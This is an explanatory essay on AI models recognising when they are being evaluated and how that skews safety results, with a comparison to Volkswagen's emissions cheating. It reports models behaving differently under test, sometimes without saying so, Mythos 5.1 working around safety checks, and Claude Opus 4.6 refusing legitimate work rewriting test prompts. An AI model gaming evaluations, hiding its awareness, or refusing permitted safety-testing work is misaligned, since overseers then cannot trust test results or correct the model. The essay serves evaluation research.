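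Telling a model about a test differs from letting it work this out, and an unusual sentence in the prompt could affect the answer for other reasons. peralice calls the Fable result very tentative because it came from a couple of days' work. Still, a fall from 34% to 7% is large enough to matter to anyone who uses a cheating benchmark to choose a model.

The kind of test a model believes it is taking may explain part of the disagreement. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts that were especially likely to make it mention testing. They sorted the mentions by whether the model's reasoning described a test of its abilities, such as following complex instructions, or a test of its safety. The model refused 35% of the time when it did not mention a test, 43% when it described a test of ability and 80% when it described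 a test of safety.

After averaging the results for each prompt, Zhuang and Aranguri also found that the model complied 57% of the time when it described an ability test and 25% of the time when it described a safety test. Adjusting the model's internal signal for awareness narrowed this 32-point gap to 24 points or widened it to 46. These figures come from one model and a selected set of prompts, so they are not typical rates. But a single count of how often a model mentions testing would combine two groups of answers with very different compliance rates.

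Models may also behave worse in a test because their actions appear to have no real consequences. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, a Microsoft study, suggests that this may make them comply more readily with harmful requests.

Experiments that edit a model's written reasoning have given mixed results. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that removing thoughts about testing made models take more covert harmful actions, while adding such thoughts made them take fewer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Knecht et al., 2026) found that similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. Both results may be right, since they concern different models and behaviours. Testers therefore need to measure the effect for each model and each kind of test instead of relying on a standard correction.

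### What developers and evaluators report

Anthropic's system cards discuss this problem in unusual detail. In October 2025, the company withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the chance to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a crime. The model had shown clear signs of recognising all three as tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to show what it would do in reality, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025).

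In early 2026 Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception and similar risks, went further and declined to give any assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It received an early version of the model on 24 January and another two days later. It found no serious misbehaviour in its first tests, but the model often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo decided it could learn little about the model without substantial new experiments that would take a long time to develop. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in the system card that Apollo's testing "should not provide evidence for or against" the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

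Apollo's decision informed readers better than a clean report with a footnoted warning would have, because they could not mistake the lack of bad results for good news. The system card does not report how often the model mentioned testing in Apollo's scenarios. In the UK institute's tests the figure for Opus 4.6 was only 2.3%, so how often a model mentions testing can depend heavily on the test as well as the model. The institute found no sabotage of safety research in its three days of testing but warned that awareness of being tested complicated this result too.

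Awareness of being tested has continued to grow in later models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more often than earlier models. Its system card for Mythos 5, from the same month, added that awareness was "not always verbalized". On 9 November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

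For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic scored each conversation in its automated safety audit for the model's awareness of being tested, based on the model's internal activity. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that this awareness seemed to have influenced a specific choice. 43% of conversations scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no information about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell in which direction the audit results may be wrong.

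### The comparison with Volkswagen

An AI model that recognises a test may change its behaviour, as Volkswagen's cars did, and get a misleading score. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed the cars to detect tests, but an AI model can learn to recognise them during training without anyone intending it to.

The follow-up study of OLMo 3, an open model, traced how this can happen. After the first stage of training, on a huge collection of text, the model mentioned testing in about 1% of its reasoning. The rate rose sharply when it was trained on sample answers written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. On a set of safety prompts, 21% of those sample answers mentioned a test, so OLMo 3 probably learned to do this from them. The rate fell during a stage that taught the model to prefer some answers to others, then rose by about half in a final stage that rewarded correct answers. The researchers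 could not explain the last increase because the answers from that stage were not public.

Heidari and colleagues found that OLMo's internal activity differed between tests and real use after the first stage of training, before anyone had trained it to act as an assistant. Recognising a test doesn't determine what a model does next, whereas Volkswagen's software always switched to road settings when it had ruled out a test.

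The High Court's definition of a defeat device requires a purpose of improving test results, so it would exclude a model that had learned by accident to behave differently when tested. A rule based on the broader American definition could cover such a model regardless of what the developer intended.

A developer whose model behaves more safely in tests than in use deserves less blame than Volkswagen if it did not intend the difference and could not reasonably have known about it. That excuse weakens once the developer's own tests have shown that the model can often tell it is being tested. If the developer then advertised the safety scores without mentioning the problem, it would be misleading its customers, even though nobody had designed the model to cheat. A developer that deliberately trained a model to be safer only in tests would be much closer to Volkswagen.

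The remedies also differ. Inspectors could identify Volkswagen's software by finding the curves that matched official tests, and the company could remove those curves. Developers can't delete an AI model's awareness of testing in the same way, because it is spread through the network and may be part of how the model represents its situation. Penalising awareness would also give developers a reason to hide it, so regulators would do better to penalise developers who conceal what they know about its effects.

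### More realistic tests and real conversations

A model that cannot tell a test from ordinary use has no basis for treating the two differently. Many current tests are easy to tell apart from ordinary use. When Li and colleagues showed three leading models transcripts from a group of common benchmarks, the models' answers indicated a test more than 83% of the time on average. In the OLMo study, the benchmark with the most realistic and detailed prompts produced the fewest mentions of testing.

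Fewer mentions of being tested do not prove that a test is realistic enough. Ivanov, who designs safety tests, found that improvements to Petri, an open-source auditing tool, made models much less likely to say they were being tested, but the models could still pick out the tests when asked. *Eval-suspicion (without full eval-awareness) probably still changes model behavior a lot* argues that even a slight suspicion could change how a model behaves. It gives the example of Claude Opus 4.8, which mentioned testing about 21% of the time but picked the test from a pair of transcripts 79% of the time.

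Ivanov reports building tests that models could not distinguish from real data. Ivanov thinks it would be acceptable for models to suspect a test even during ordinary use, as long as they could not tell the two apart. A model that was always cautious because it always suspected a test would be safer in practice, and its test results would be a fair guide to its behaviour.

Making tests realistic is also laborious, and AI models do not always help. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 once refused a request to rewrite test prompts so that a model could not recognise them as tests, because Claude treated the request as an attempt to undermine safety testing.

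Testers can reuse real requests instead of inventing scenarios. Anthropic took 9,000 random requests that its staff had given to its coding tool, reran them with Opus 4.6 and found no sabotage. By the rule that Kaur used for safety benchmarks, 9,000 independent requests without a failure would rule out a failure rate above about one in 3,000. The result is reassuring about everyday work at Anthropic but much less informative about rare situations in which a model might have a strong reason to misbehave, since few ordinary requests create such a reason.

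Old conversations may also contain clues, because the earlier answers in them came from a different model. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed removing the last answer from a real conversation and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that even replacing up to nine messages did not remove the effect of the original model's style. They recommend using conversations from the same model family, but a developer may not have enough of these before releasing a new one. Real conversations also contain private information, which makes them hard to share with outside evaluators.

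### Reducing awareness inside the model

Researchers can run the same test twice, once normally and once after weakening the model's internal signal that it is being tested. If the model behaves worse the second time, the first score may have been too favourable.

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tried this on a model whose behavior in real use they knew. They had trained it to add notes called type hints to its computer code more often in tests than in real use. Weakening the signal made it write code in tests as it did in real use. They had found the signal in the model before this training, so the method did not depend on knowing how the training would change it.

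Results for commercial models are less clear. Hobbhahn describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which misbehaviour rose as stated awareness of testing fell. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic weakened four signals and compared the effects with those of random changes of the same strength. Weakening one signal, based on the contrast between a test and an ordinary conversation, moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to help with harmful requests. Weakening the other three had much smaller effects. In tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the rate of misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever signal Anthropic weakened.

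The increase could mean that Opus 4.6 is less safe in real use than its normal test results indicate. But Anthropic notes that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises malicious users. In that case, weakening the signal would make the model easier to misuse than the unmodified version. The near-zero results are also inconclusive, because when Anthropic used a second model to interpret Opus 4.6's internal activity in the blackmail scenario, it found that unstated awareness remained fairly high even after stated awareness had almost disappeared.

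The comparison is therefore better for detecting a problem than for calculating a corrected score. It is also hard for outsiders to repeat because it requires access to the model's internal activity.

### Why developers should not train models to stop mentioning tests

Apollo declined to assess Opus 4.6 because the model's outputs mentioned testing so often, which could give an AI developer a reason to train its next model not to mention it. The number of mentions would then become a target, and the easiest way to reduce it would be to remove the words without changing the behaviour.

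Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, showed that a model can behave differently in tests without mentioning testing in its reasoning. They used models trained to write more type hints in tests than in real use, and replaced parts of the models' reasoning until no mention of testing remained. One model still used type hints 7% more in test-like situations, and the gap for a smaller model was 65%. An evaluator who relied on the written reasoning would have found no awareness in either model.

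Training that penalised mentions of testing could have a similar effect. A low count in any later evaluation would then be ambiguous, because the model might have failed to recognise the test or only learned not to mention it. The count is most useful when developers neither reward nor punish what a model writes in its reasoning.

Anthropic says it tried to avoid any direct influence of this kind on Opus 4.6, although a technical error affected fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. It also taught the model to reason partly from examples written by earlier Claude models, so training could still have shaped how often the model mentioned testing. A developer that filtered mentions of testing out of those examples could make the indicator unreliable without ever penalising the model.

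### Checking test results against incidents

A record of what an AI model does in real use is the closest equivalent of a road test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, usually to finish a task for the user. A behaviour that rare would have only about a 5% chance of appearing in a test of 500 independent prompts, even if the model could not recognise the test.

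In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made it less certain. Those incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations rather than ordinary use, but they involved behaviour that the company had not adequately allowed for in its earlier assessment. Developers could routinely check their assessments by publishing a forecast of how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur in real use, and later comparing it with the number of incidents.

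Incident counts also have weaknesses, because they record harm only after it happens and, like counts of workplace injuries, include only what someone notices and reports. Developers hold most of the records and may prefer a low count. An independent evaluator could check a random sample of the records, with private details removed, to estimate how many incidents developers missed.
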